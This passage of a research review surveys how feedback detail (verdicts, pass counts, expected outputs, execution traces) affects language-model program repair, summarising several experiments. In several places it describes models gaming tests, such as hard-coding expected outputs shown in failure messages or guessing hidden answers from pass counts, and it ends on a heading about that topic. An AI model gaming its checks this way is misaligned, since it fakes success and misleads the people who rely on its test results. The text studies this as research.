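In a smaller Java experiment, GPT-4o-mini repaired 43 of 50 logical faults with the plain message and 41 with test output, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Java tests checked only whether a condition was true, so their output contained little beyond the verdict. GPT-4o-mini had also created the faults, which may have made them easy for it to recognise.

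Akazawa, Matsumoto and Yoshida (2026), in *客観的指標に基づくローカル LLMのコード修復能力とモデル特性の分析* (an analysis of how well locally run models repair code), found a verdict less useful. They tested ten open models, with 3.8 to 46.7 billion parameters, on HumanEval, allowing up to ten rounds of repair. In one condition, the models were shown only whether the program had passed. In another, they were shown the traceback, the input, and the expected and actual outputs. A third condition added instructions to explain the error and plan a fix before writing code.

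Telling the models only whether they had passed or failed brought no meaningful improvement over a single attempt. With details and the planning instructions, GPT-OSS 20B rose from 56% on its first attempt to 91%, but Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model, fell from 75% to 68%. Llama 3 8B dropped below its single-attempt score as soon as it received the details. Akazawa and colleagues call the models that benefit from more information "learners" and the others "confused".

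The scoring makes this division doubtful. A problem counted as solved if any program in the series passed, so later feedback could not undo a first-attempt success. Feedback alone therefore could not have lowered Command R's score, and its first attempts must have differed between conditions. Variation of that size could hide a modest benefit from verdicts. Detailed feedback also had an unfair advantage. The tests that produced the messages also decided the score, so a model could gain by hard-coding the expected outputs it had read.

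HumanEval is also poorly suited to detecting small differences, because each of its 164 exercises is worth 0.6 percentage points. In the experiment by Chen, Tao and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 94.5% of them at the first attempt, which left only nine to repair. On the harder contest problems that Gehring and colleagues used, a model trained with full messages clearly outperformed one trained with only a request to try again.

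### Counts and per-test verdicts

If the only feedback after every attempt is "failed", a policy cannot distinguish a program that is nearly right from one that has got worse. A count of passed tests often shows the difference. If an edit raises the count from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5, the policy can keep the edit and work on the remaining failure.

The level of detail matters most when a program has several faults. Suppose it has three, each breaking different tests, and the policy has ten candidate edits for each fault, only one of them right. With a single verdict for the whole suite, the policy has to get all three edits right at once, which could take up to 1,000 submissions. With a count of passing tests, it can work on one fault at a time and keep any edit that raises the count, which takes at most 30 submissions. With a verdict for each test, it can test edits for all three faults at once,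 so ten submissions are enough if it knows which tests belong to which fault.

Counts can mislead as well. Suppose the policy changes the median program so that it always returns the mean of two neighbouring middle values:

```python
def median(xs):
    ys = sorted(xs)
    mid = len(ys) // 2
    return (ys[mid-1] + ys[mid]) / 2
```

The two even-length tests now pass, and the three odd-length tests fail, assuming that each uses at least three different numbers. The number of passing tests has dropped from 3 to 2, although the new line is what the old program lacked for even-length lists. A policy that relies on the count will discard that line. Per-test verdicts would show that the passing and failing tests have switched, which suggests that the function needs both formulas and a way to choose between them. If the tests have names such as `test_four_numbers`, the names also indicate that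 the choice depends on whether the list's length is even or odd.

A failure count gives the policy little information when a wrong method fails every test. It can also keep the policy using a method that passes some tests but can't pass them all. For example, a slow program may pass 18 of 20 tests and time out on the other two, while a fast algorithm that would pass all 20 may score zero until the policy has finished writing it.

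A count lets a policy improve its code step by step, but the policy can also use it to guess the tests' answers, because a correct guess improves the count just as a repair does. By changing one answer at a time, a policy that cannot check brackets could learn 20 yes-or-no answers in at most 20 submissions. Per-test verdicts make the guessing even faster. The risk is much smaller for a task like computing a median, where a policy that does not understand the task is unlikely to guess an answer such as 2.5.

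Whether the policy can work out the answers from failure counts also depends on how many times it may submit. In an episode with three attempts, it sees only two counts before writing its last program, too few to be sure of all 20 answers. An agent with unlimited submissions can collect as many counts as it needs.

It is unclear how these benefits and risks balance in practice. A limited search found no experiment that compared a count with a bare verdict while keeping everything else the same. Readers may also be unable to make the comparison from published repair experiments unless the descriptions specify what the model read. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) recommends that researchers report how detailed the feedback was, which tests the agent could identify, how many rounds it had, and whether the messages came from visible or hidden tests.

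## Assertion messages and expected versus actual outputs

A failure message with values gives the policy a counterexample to its program's correctness: an input on which the program fails, the output the test expected, and the output the program returned. A verdict or count contains none of these.

The policy can trace a counterexample through the code. Given `input [3, 1, 2, 4]: expected 2.5, got 3`, it can sort the list to `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, calculate that `len(xs)//2` is 2, and determine that the program returns the element at position 2, which is 3. With only a verdict, it would first have to find a failing input and work out the correct output.

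The two outputs also show the size and form of the error. A number that is too large by one often comes from a loop that runs one extra time. If the program returned `None` instead of a list, it probably lacks a `return` statement. If it returned 0.30000000000000004 instead of 0.3, the method may be correct apart from rounding.

Sometimes a counterexample corrects a misreading of the task. For example, if a policy takes the upper of the two middle values as the median, an expected output of 2.5 shows that it should average them instead.

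A few examples rarely settle the rule, though. In the median task, the failing tests expect 2.5 for `[3, 1, 2, 4]` and 15 for `[10, 20]`, but these are also the means of the two lists. A policy could rewrite its program to return the mean of all the numbers in any list of even length. The new program would pass all five tests but return 4 for `[1, 2, 3, 10]`, whose median is 2.5. It would be computing its answers with the wrong rule rather than hard-coding them.

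An assertion message can name the violated property instead of giving the expected output. "Wrong median for an even-length list", for example, applies to every list of even length and contains no answer for the policy to copy. But it doesn't show how far off the program was, and it helps only if the test's author foresaw the mistake and the policy has learned the correct rule. Some properties, such as "the output must be in ascending order", are easy to check on any input, so a policy with a sandbox can find its own counterexamples. An environment can also name the property and print the input and actual output without the expected output.

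### Six kinds of feedback on faulty programs

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) built *FeedbackEval*, a benchmark of faulty Python programs, to find out which kinds of message help most. They created some of the programs by applying fixed rules to correct code, such as swapping an operator, and others by asking GPT-4o-mini to insert a subtle mistake. They also collected GPT-4o-mini's own failed attempts. The revised version of February 2026 has 3,914 faulty programs for 572 tasks from HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified and CoderEval (a set of functions taken from open-source projects).

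The model reads the faulty program, a description of what the function should do, some of the surrounding code and one kind of feedback. Repair@1 is the percentage of programs that pass the tests after one attempt at repair. These are the averages for five models in the revised version:

| Feedback | What the model reads | Repair@1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed | a combination of several kinds | 63.6 |
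| LLM-Expert | advice from a language model that has seen the reference solution | 62.9 |
| Test | failing tests and their expected results | 57.9 |
| Minimal | "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1 |
| Compiler | warnings from pylint, which checks code without running it | 49.2 |
| LLM-Skilled | advice from a language model without the reference solution | 48.8 |

The repair rate was 4.8 percentage points higher with test output than with the plain sentence, close to what Lalonde and colleagues found with the same sentence. The gap was similar in the first version of the benchmark, which tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2.5-72B. Those models repaired 61.0% of programs with test output and 56.9% with the plain sentence. The benefit varied between models. On HumanEval, GLM-4-Plus repaired 83.5% of the programs with test output and 75.3% with the plain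 sentence, while Claude did slightly worse with test output, repairing 84.1% compared with 85.3%.

The benefit also grew when the models had more attempts. In another experiment with the first version, each model could revise its program up to three times and received a new message of the same kind after each failure. On HumanEval, the five models averaged 83.0% after one round with test output and 80.3% with the plain sentence. After three rounds, the averages were 89.1% and 83.2%. This is probably because the failing tests change as the program changes, whereas the plain sentence stays the same. Dai and colleagues ran this experiment only once, so some of the difference could be noise.

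These figures probably overstate how much seeing expected and actual values helps a model with real repair. As in Arimbur's experiment, the tests used for feedback were also used for scoring, so hard-coding the expected outputs would have counted as success. The test output also didn't always consist of expected and actual values. In the first version, 2,213 of the 3,736 faulty programs failed an assertion, and most of the others crashed, which gave the model a traceback.

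The benchmark also provides little evidence about tasks the model has misread, because many of its faulty programs are a single edit away from a correct one, and the model can infer a program's purpose from its code. When Dai and colleagues removed the function's description from the prompt, Claude 3.5's repair rate on 100 CoderEval programs fell only from 49.5% to 47.4%.

Feedback can be worse than the plain sentence if it points to the wrong problem. Pylint can find an undefined name, but it can't detect that a median function returns 3 instead of 2.5, and its style warnings may distract the model. Advice from a language model can also miss the fault. In one example from the first version, a function failed because it passed too many arguments in a call. The advice was about handling encryption keys and hashes, and the model that received it added exception handling and left the faulty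 call in place.

Advice from a model that had seen the reference solution did 14 points better than advice from a model that had not. Some of that gain may come from details of the solution that the model included in its advice, which would be a leak in a training environment.

### Is the quality of the explanation the limit?

The claim that poor feedback limits repair goes back to Olausson and colleagues, who found that repair gained little over resampling. Their environment returned either an error or one input on which the program's output was wrong. They thought these messages were too general to help much, so they had a model write a short explanation of the fault before the repair. They could then improve the explanation without changing the repair model.

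Repair improved when a stronger model wrote the explanations. On APPS, GPT-3.5 did better at every budget with explanations from GPT-4 than with its own explanations or with resampling. The same was true of the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama with explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Olausson and colleagues asked 16 people to explain the faults in 40 programs that GPT-4 had written, with two people for each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each explanation. 33.3% of the repairs passed when GPT-4 used its own explanations, and 52.6% passed when it used the human ones. On the hardest, competition-level problems, the pass rate was 3.7% with GPT-4's explanations and 14.7% with the human ones.

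The human explanations were more accurate. The researchers judged 7 of the 80 to be obviously wrong, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. The participants also admitted uncertainty seven times, and GPT-4 never did. Only two human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution.

That GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and later models can do more with the message alone, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the experiment by Chen, Tao and colleagues. Gehring and colleagues made repair more effective by training models with such messages. The limit that Olausson and colleagues found therefore came partly from the models' ability to interpret a counterexample. The gap between the two kinds of advice in *FeedbackEval* suggests that accurate explanations still help, but access to the reference solution makes that gap hard to interpret.

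### A placebo for failure messages

*FeedbackEval* gives every model a faulty program to repair, so it can't show whether the model would have done better by starting again. Any comparison between a detailed message and a short one is also hard to interpret, because the detailed message makes the prompt longer and changes its layout. Either change can affect what a language model writes, whatever the message contains.

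In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) dealt with both problems in an experiment on three small models: Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B, and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. İşcan selected 290 model-task pairs in which none of the model's eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. These pairs cover 202 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

Under each condition, the model wrote four new programs for every pair. A pair counted as solved if at least one program passed both the visible and hidden tests. In the conditions that included a failed program, the model saw the earlier program that had passed the most visible tests. "Facts" were up to six visible tests that a failed program had not passed, each with its input and expected output.

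| Text added to the task | Average prompt length, in characters | Pairs solved, out of 290 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (resampling) | 406 | 26 |
| Failed program and facts | 1,483 | 26 |
| Facts alone | 655 | 15 |
| Failed program and placebo | 1,476 | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 1,290 | 8 |

Adding facts to the failed program clearly helped. The models solved 21 pairs with the program and facts but not with the program alone, and the reverse happened in three, a net gain of 18. But each condition had its own series of attempts, so the models were not always given the same failed program in both.

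İşcan's placebo allows a fairer comparison because it kept the failed program, the instruction to correct it and the layout, but replaced each fact with a general statement about what a program should do. If the facts helped only because bullet points made the prompt look more like a debugging session, the placebo should have helped about as much. The models solved 22 pairs with facts but not with the placebo, and seven with the placebo but not with facts. The content of the facts therefore seems to have mattered, although the two lists also differed in vocabulary and in how many numbers they contained.

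However, the facts brought no net gain over resampling. Twenty pairs were solved only with the facts, 20 only with resampling, and six with both. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because only 9% of the pairs were solved under each condition and the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 4.4 percentage points in either direction.

The expected outputs do not seem to have led these models to hard-code answers. With the program and facts, the models passed the visible tests in 35 pairs, and in 26 of those they also passed the hidden tests. With resampling, they passed the visible tests in 42 pairs and also passed the hidden tests in 26 of those.

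Showing the failed program alone was worse than showing nothing. The models that saw a failed program also read the instruction "Your solution failed the tests. Write a corrected, different solution." To check whether the instruction caused the harm, İşcan also tested the models with only the instruction added to the task, and they solved 23 pairs. So most of the harm came from the failed program, or from the extra length it added to the prompt.

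The benefit of the facts was less stable than the main result suggests. İşcan first noticed it in an earlier run on the same 290 pairs, then repeated the test with newly written programs in the main experiment. On 60 other pairs, the placebo did slightly better than the facts. Three pairs were solved only with the placebo, and one only with the facts. That sample is too small to settle the matter.

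İşcan also looked for tasks where facts might beat resampling. In the main results, the program and facts solved ten more pairs than resampling when the best earlier program had already passed at least a third of the visible tests, and eight fewer when it had passed none. This makes sense, since a counterexample is easier to use when most of the program is right. But in a new test on 69 pairs of the first kind, the lead over resampling was six pairs, which could be due to chance, and the lead over the placebo was only one. A message that added the program's actual outputs and any exceptions also beat its own placebo by one pair.

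The small size of the models limits what these results show. To use a counterexample, a model has to trace its program on the input, find where the result goes wrong and change the right line without breaking the rest. Models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters may fail at any of these steps. They solved fewer pairs when given extra input-output examples without a failed program than when given the task alone, which suggests that they had trouble using the added text at all. İşcan also chose tasks that these models had already failed eight times, and did no training. A larger policy, or one trained with reinforcement learning to use such messages, could do considerably better than resampling, as Gehring and colleagues' trained models did.

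### Repeating the failed program

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether models do worse after seeing a failed program because they tend to copy it. The study covers six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In one setting, the models called tools in a simulated office, for example to find a contact or create a calendar event. In the other, three of them repaired short Python programs from MBPP after reading the interpreter's real error output.

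Gumaan measured how likely a model was to write a particular failed action, `a`, before the attempt and again after the conversation included both `a` and its error message:

`G = log P(a | before) − log P(a | after)`

If the message works as intended, the action becomes less likely and `G` is positive. For every model, the average `G` was negative in both settings. It was about −1.03 per token of the action, so the record of the failure made each token about 2.8 times as likely.

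In the tool-calling setting, Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. The failed call's share of the total probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they produced exactly the failed call in 19% of cases after the attempt and in none before it. The rate after the attempt ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for two of the others.

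Gumaan separated the effect of the error message from that of the failed call by replacing the message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had succeeded. In the tool-calling setting, the failed call with this neutral reply still produced 83% of the increase. The error message added to the increase, perhaps because it repeated the names of the tool and its arguments. In program repair, the error output made the failed program slightly less likely, but having the program in the conversation typically had an effect about 61 times as large.

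When Gumaan shortened the error message to the name of its category, the probability of repeating the failed call hardly changed. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls did not help either. If larger models behave the same way, adding detail to a message may do little to stop a policy from retrying its first approach.

In the program-repair results, a rise in the probability of each token of the failed program is not harmful in itself. Gumaan made each faulty program by changing one thing in a correct one, so a good repair should repeat nearly all of the faulty program. The tool-calling results are more worrying, because the failed call gained much more probability than the correct call, which also became more likely on average.

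One remedy was to replace the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong. This eliminated 76% of the increase in the tool-calling setting, and in program repair it made the failed program less likely than it had been before the attempt. But it also removes the code that the policy is supposed to fix. İşcan's models solved 15 pairs when they read only the facts and 26 when they also had the failed program, so avoiding repetition is not enough to produce a correct program.

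Deleting the failed attempt and trying again produced the most repetition in Gumaan's models, 2.6 times as much as keeping the usual record of the failure. This seems to contradict İşcan's results, in which starting again was one of the two best conditions. The difference probably comes from how tokens were selected. A model that always outputs the most likely next token will produce the same text whenever it is given the same prompt, whereas İşcan's models sampled at random among likely tokens and could produce a different program each time.

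Larger models may copy less. Within each family of models, Gumaan found a weaker effect in the larger model, and a line fitted to all six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time puts that point between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against treating it as a prediction. Gehring and colleagues' results with untrained Llama models fit the trend, since only the larger model did better by repair than by resampling, but their experiment did not measure copying.

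## Tracebacks and recorded runtime values

Expected and actual outputs show that a program went wrong and by how much, but the model still has to work out which line to change. A traceback usually points close to that line when the program crashes, but usually not when it runs to the end and returns a wrong answer.

In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn explain the difference with a model from software testing. A fault becomes visible in three steps. The program executes the faulty line, the line puts a wrong value into the program's state, and the wrong value reaches something the environment checks. A crash usually happens at the second step, because the wrong value breaks a rule of the language and the interpreter stops, while a wrong answer appears only after the third step.

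For example, Python's `xs.sort()` sorts a list in place and returns `None`, so a median function that begins like this will crash:

```python
    ys = xs.sort()
    mid = len(ys) // 2
```

The traceback shows that the second line failed because an object of type `NoneType` has no length. The fault is one line higher and is easy to find by tracing `ys`. Sometimes the fault is further from the line that fails, for instance when one function stores a `None` that another function reads much later.

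Now suppose that the function sorts correctly but sets `mid` to `len(ys) // 2 - 1`. For `[3, 1, 2, 4]`, this makes `mid` 1, which is a valid value, so every line runs and the function returns 1.5 instead of 2.5. The traceback shows only the line of the test, wherever the fault is in the function.

### Repair rates by type of error

Models repair crashes more often than wrong answers. Arimbur sorted the HumanEval failures of seven models by the type of error in the first program and counted how many the models fixed within four rounds of repair. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, did the same for much smaller models (1 to 3 billion parameters). One model wrote a program, and the same model or another revised it up to three times after reading the full traceback. The ranges in the table cover the different combinations of models.

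| Error | Arimbur, HumanEval | McAndrews, HumanEval | McAndrews, MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefined name | about 77% | 50–67% | 25–55% |
| Invalid syntax | about 66% | 100% (few cases) | 40% (few cases) |
| Wrong type | not given | 33–67% | 22–67% |
| Assertion failure | about 45% | 4–24% | 7–35% |

Arimbur's models repaired about 63% of assertion failures on MBPP, where the programs are shorter.

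The poor location is only one possible reason for the gap. HumanEval's tests are plain `assert` statements, so the message for a wrong answer also omits the value the program returned. The tasks probably differ too, and better messages would not close the part of the gap that comes from this difference. A model can leave out an import on a task it can otherwise solve, while a wrong answer more often means that it could not solve the task.

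An exact error location does not guarantee a repair either. On two HumanEval problems, every model that McAndrews tested used the same non-existent name and kept using it, even though the traceback identified the name each time. Fixing a crash can also reveal a wrong answer that the crash had hidden. A program written by one of Arimbur's models failed with a type error, then an assertion failure, then a type error again before it passed.

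Most failures that remain after repair are wrong answers. Adnan and Kuhn gave four models up to five repair attempts per task. Assertion failures made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench (1,140 Python tasks that call functions from many libraries), 93% on LiveCodeBench and all 40 on HumanEval. In earlier runs with related models, assertion failures rose from 47% of all errors for a 7-billion-parameter model to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter one. So as models improve, tracebacks become relevant to a smaller share of their mistakes.

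### Values beside the lines that produced them

An environment can show where a wrong answer arose by recording the program's variables while it runs. Python allows this without any change to the program, through a hook that calls a recording function at each line. The result, an execution trace, can go into the message as comments on the program itself. For the median function with the wrong `mid`, the model would read something like this:

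```python
def median(xs):                          # xs = [3, 1, 2, 4]
    ys = sorted(xs)                      # ys = [1, 2, 3, 4]
    mid = len(ys) // 2 - 1               # mid = 1
    if len(ys) % 2 == 1: return ys[mid]  # condition is false
    return (ys[mid-1] + ys[mid]) / 2     # returns 1.5
```

The sorted list is right, and its two middle values are at positions 1 and 2. The last line averages positions `mid-1` and `mid`, so `mid` should be 2, but the comment shows that it is 1. The trace can have higher mutual information with the faulty line than the returned value does, if the model can use the trace.

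*Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) introduced LDB, an early system of this kind. LDB divides a program into basic blocks, stretches of code that always run from start to finish without branching. It then runs the program on a failed visible test and records the variables after each block. A language model judges whether each block did what the task requires and uses those judgements to write a new program. The cycle repeats up to ten times.

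With GPT-3.5, LDB raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 73.8% to 82.9%. Much of that gain did not require recorded values. When the model wrote its own trace by imagining the program's execution, it reached 80.5%, four problems fewer than with LDB. PyCapsule, another system, returned a trimmed error message without a trace, and its developers reported 85.2% with the same model. Adnan and Kuhn, who built on PyCapsule, point out that the two systems were never compared under controlled conditions.

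*NExT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) trained PaLM 2-L, a Google model, to read traces. The researchers wrote the runtime values as inline comments, numbered them in order of execution and left out the middle iterations of loops. The model read faulty programs with their traces and wrote 32 explanations and fixes for each program. The researchers kept the explanations whose fixes passed the tests, trained the model on them, and repeated the process ten times.

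Before training, PaLM 2-L repaired 23.2% of a set of faulty MBPP programs at the first attempt, and a manual check found that only about 30% of its explanations of the errors were correct. After training with traces, it repaired 49.3%. After the same training without traces, it repaired 44.1%, so traces account for about five of the 26 points gained, and the rest came from practice at explaining and fixing programs.

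Later results are less encouraging. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on repair examples, both without traces and with traces in several formats. The best format for repair described the execution in ordinary sentences and added between 0.3 and 1.4 points over training without traces. No format was consistently best across repair, code generation and reasoning about programs. The results may differ because these models learned from traces in a fixed format, whereas PaLM 2-L learned from explanations it had written itself that had led to a working fix.

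For models without special training, the most direct comparison comes from Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 faulty programs from three collections: students' Python exercises (Refactory), Python contest submissions (RunBugRun) and Java versions of HumanEval problems with inserted bugs. One prompt contained the failing test, and the other added a trace of that test. These are the percentages of fixes that passed every test:

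| Collection | GPT-3.5, test only | GPT-3.5, test and trace | GPT-4, test only | GPT-4, test and trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refactory | 52.5 | 50.9 | 79.1 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval-Java | 38.0 | 33.4 | 49.3 | 51.1 |
| RunBugRun | 46.5 | 44.5 | 52.9 | 55.8 |

The trace helped in two of six cases, both with GPT-4, the stronger model. The trace lowered GPT-4's repair rate only on Refactory, by five points, even though those traces contained information that GPT-4 could not reliably work out for itself. When asked to write the trace of a failing Refactory program, GPT-4 produced an exact match only 26% of the time.

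*TraceCoder* (2026) describes a more elaborate system in which cooperating agents add recording code to a program, analyse the resulting trace and repair the fault. The paper reports that the system consistently outperformed methods that work from final results alone. But the system also keeps a history of earlier repairs to avoid repeating mistakes, so its lead cannot be credited to the traces alone.

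### Traces against resampling at the same budget

Adnan and Kuhn designed their experiment to answer a question these comparisons leave open, whether a model should read a trace or start again. They used four Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and started with an ordinary repair loop. Each model wrote a program for every task and could revise it up to five times. Before each revision, it read an error message, which included the input, expected output and actual output if the failing test was visible.

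They then kept only the tasks on which a model had used up all six programs and ended with an assertion failure. Each model attempted its remaining tasks again in three ways:

- **Resampling:** six independent programs, with no feedback.
- **One trace:** a new repair loop of up to six programs, in which the message for an assertion failure also contained the program annotated with its values on the first failing test.
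- **All traces:** the same loop with a trace for every failing visible test.

The table counts each task once for every model that had failed it.

| Tasks left by ordinary repair | Number | Resampling | One trace | All traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigCodeBench, 7B | 320 | 84 | 93 | 76 |
| BigCodeBench, 14B | 258 | 64 | 85 | 68 |
| BigCodeBench, 32B | 222 | 45 | 63 | 66 |
| BigCodeBench, 72B | 214 | 34 | 58 | 51 |
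| BigCodeBench, total | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval, total | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench, total | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

Of 1,014 BigCodeBench tasks, one trace repaired 299 (29.5%) and resampling repaired 227 (22.4%). (The paper's abstract and conclusion give 26.7% for one trace, but 299 of 1,014 is 29.5%, and the paper's accuracy figures for the whole benchmark also fit 299.) Across all of BigCodeBench, including the tasks that ordinary repair had already solved, the lead is smaller, at 78.4% against 76.8%.

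The trace's lead over resampling grew with model size. Resampling repaired 26% of the 7B model's remaining tasks but only 16% of the 72B model's, while one trace repaired 27% to 33% for every model. The larger models had failed fewer tasks, so the ones they had left were probably harder. Adnan and Kuhn also suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program each time it restarts, and that feedback leads it to write a different one.

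Six newly sampled programs solved more than a fifth of the BigCodeBench tasks and half of the HumanEval tasks on which six programs in a repair loop had just failed. A loop that begins with an unlucky first program can use all its attempts trying to improve it. The trace loops also began with a new program, written before any feedback, which passed on 9.5% of the BigCodeBench tasks, so about a third of the 299 repairs did not depend on a trace.

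It is unclear how much of the remaining lead came from the recorded values, because the models that read a trace also read the input and both outputs, while the models that resampled read none of these. The obvious control would be to run the ordinary loop a second time on the same tasks, which would have solved some of them by chance and some by using the outputs. Without that control, the experiment shows that a full message with a trace beats no message on BigCodeBench, but not that adding the trace to the message helps.

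Scoring may have favoured the trace loops too. On BigCodeBench and HumanEval, the tests that produced the messages also decided the score, and only the models in the repair loops had seen expected outputs that they could hard-code. Because those models saw expected outputs, the experiment also cannot show how useful a trace would be in an environment that records values but withholds the expected output.

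The clearest change was in what the models did after a failure. On BigCodeBench, they resubmitted exactly the same code in 28% of repair attempts in the ordinary loop and 8% with one trace. On HumanEval, the share fell from 23% to 6%. With a trace, the models also made larger edits and more often increased the number of passing tests, doing so in 17% of attempts instead of 13% on BigCodeBench and 24% instead of 12% on HumanEval.

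This fits Gumaan's finding that much smaller models became more likely to repeat a failed action once it was in the conversation. But part of the fall in resubmissions comes from how the tasks were chosen. The ordinary runs were included in the comparison because they had failed six times, and a model that keeps submitting the same code is bound to fail. A second run without traces would probably also have contained fewer repetitions.

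### Contest problems and hidden tests

On LiveCodeBench, the model solved 29 of the 449 tasks with resampling, 22 with one trace and 20 with all traces. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that traces help. LiveCodeBench differs from the other two benchmarks in two ways. It has hidden tests, and when one failed, the environment reported only "a hidden test failed". It also consists of contest problems, which usually require the model to find an algorithm.

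Hidden tests explain some of the result. In 27.8% of these tasks, the ordinary loop had ended with a program that passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones. The environment had no failing input it could show, so it could not return a trace, and the model had to revise its program from a single verdict. Adnan and Kuhn had predicted that repair would do no better than fresh samples in this case. The totals are consistent with that prediction. Of the 22 tasks that the one-trace loop solved, the first program solved 11, and up to five revisions solved the other 11. However, the paper does not report repairs separately for the tasks that failed only on hidden tests.

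To separate the two explanations, Adnan and Kuhn also judged success on the visible tests alone, where the model had a trace whenever its program returned a wrong answer. With one trace, the models passed the visible tests on 28.5% of the tasks, against 27.8% with the ordinary loop. Even that small difference overstates the benefit of the trace, because the researchers had already removed every task that the ordinary loop had solved completely. Two of the four models did worse with the trace, and the 72B model dropped from 38.4% to 29.3%.

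Adnan and Kuhn think the problems themselves are the reason. A trace helps with a slip, where the program doesn't correctly implement the method the model chose. In contest problems, the model more often chooses a wrong method and implements it correctly. Suppose the task is to make an amount with the fewest coins, and the program always takes the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it makes 6 from a 4 and two 1s, but the right answer is two 3s. The trace shows the remaining amount going from 6 to 2 to 1 to 0, as it should under this method, and no value looks out of place. A model that relies on the trace may keep editing a method it should abandon.

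This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody classified the causes of the failures. If it is right, the choice between tracing and resampling depends on the task as well as the message. Adnan and Kuhn recommend using traces only for assertion failures on visible tests, and generating a new program for contest problems and failures on hidden tests.

### Why one trace did better than all of them

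With a trace for every failing test, the models repaired a total of 261 BigCodeBench tasks, 38 fewer than with one trace. They also repaired three fewer tasks on HumanEval and two fewer on LiveCodeBench. The 32B model, however, did slightly better on BigCodeBench with all traces. Each condition had only one run.

One reason is that extra traces are often redundant. If `mid` is too small for `[3, 1, 2, 4]`, it is also too small for `[10, 20]`, and the second trace shows the same fault as the first. Haque and colleagues found a similar pattern with failing tests alone, where including all of them in the prompt did slightly worse than including one. They suggest that one failure is usually enough to guide the model because the faulty program already contains most of the information it needs. A program with two separate faults would be an exception, but a repair loop can address the second fault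 in the next round.

Length also seems to do harm. In Adnan and Kuhn's experiment, 25% of the models' replies on BigCodeBench and 32% on HumanEval mentioned the trace when the models were given one, compared with 19% and 15% when they were given all the traces. Mentioning a trace is a rough sign of using it, but the models apparently used the traces less when they had more of them.

Haque and colleagues found that the median trace was longer for failed fixes than for correct ones on HumanEval-Java and RunBugRun, but shorter on Refactory. Long traces may not have caused the failures on the first two datasets, since complicated programs produce longer traces and are also harder to fix. The researchers' attempt to shorten the traces is better evidence that length hurts. When a version of GPT-4 condensed each trace before the repair, GPT-4's repair rate on HumanEval-Java rose from 51.1% to 57.2%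 and GPT-3.5's from 33.4% to 43.0%. But the condensing model may also have helped by singling out values that looked suspicious.

More detail within a trace can also be a disadvantage. Zhong and colleagues tested LDB with variables recorded after each line, each basic block or each function. Recording after each block gave the best accuracy and used the fewest tokens. They suggest that a single line is too little for the model to judge, while recording values once per function leaves too much code unexplained. LDB needed about eight rounds per program when it recorded values after each function.

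### The cost of long feedback

Loops and recursion make the length of a trace unpredictable. The median function needs five comments, but a loop that runs 10,000 times can produce 10,000 entries for a single line. Haque and colleagues found traces longer than that in every collection. They cut prompts off at 200 lines, which truncated almost 10% of the RunBugRun prompts that included traces. When they wrote the values as comments beside the code, truncation could also remove part of the program. These inline traces did worse than separate ones in four of six cases.

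Systems that use traces therefore have to decide what to leave out:

- **Repeated values:** Adnan and Kuhn keep the first four and last two values of a long sequence, shorten any value of more than 40 characters, and limit the whole trace to 6,000 characters.
- **Unchanged variables:** Ni and colleagues record only the variables that a line has changed. With this format and shortened loops, 95% of their examples fit into 2,000 tokens, compared with 60% in an older format that listed every executed line.
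- **Whole sections of the run:** LDB samples a limited number of blocks.
- **Everything except chosen points:** in *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026), a language model picks suspicious places in the program, and the environment records only selected variables and branches there.

Each of these can miss the value that matters. If the error occurs in the 500th pass of a loop, a trace that keeps only the first four and last two passes will omit it, and a probe in the wrong place will show nothing unusual.

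A longer message also has to pay for itself in tokens. The total cost of a repair loop is the number of calls to the model multiplied by the tokens per call. If a trace makes each call ρ times as long, the loop breaks even only when it reduces the number of calls by at least

`1 − 1/ρ`

In Adnan and Kuhn's experiment, including one trace made calls 1.15 to 1.21 times as long, so it had to reduce the number of calls by 13% to 17% to keep their total length from growing. Including all traces made calls 1.5 to 1.7 times as long, which would require a reduction of 33% to 41%.

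| Compared with the ordinary loop | Calls, one trace | Total tokens, one trace | Total tokens, all traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigCodeBench | −16% | −3.9% | +28.2% |
| HumanEval | −30% | −16.0% | +19.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | −3% | +16.7% | +48.9% |

The savings are larger than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose tasks on which the ordinary loop had used all six calls and still failed, so any new run that solved some of them early had to use fewer calls. On a normal mixture of tasks, ordinary repair would also stop early on many, and adding the trace would save less. Resampling uses fewer prompt tokens per call than any of these loops, because each prompt contains only the task, without the earlier programs or messages.

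## How models hard-code expected outputs they have been shown

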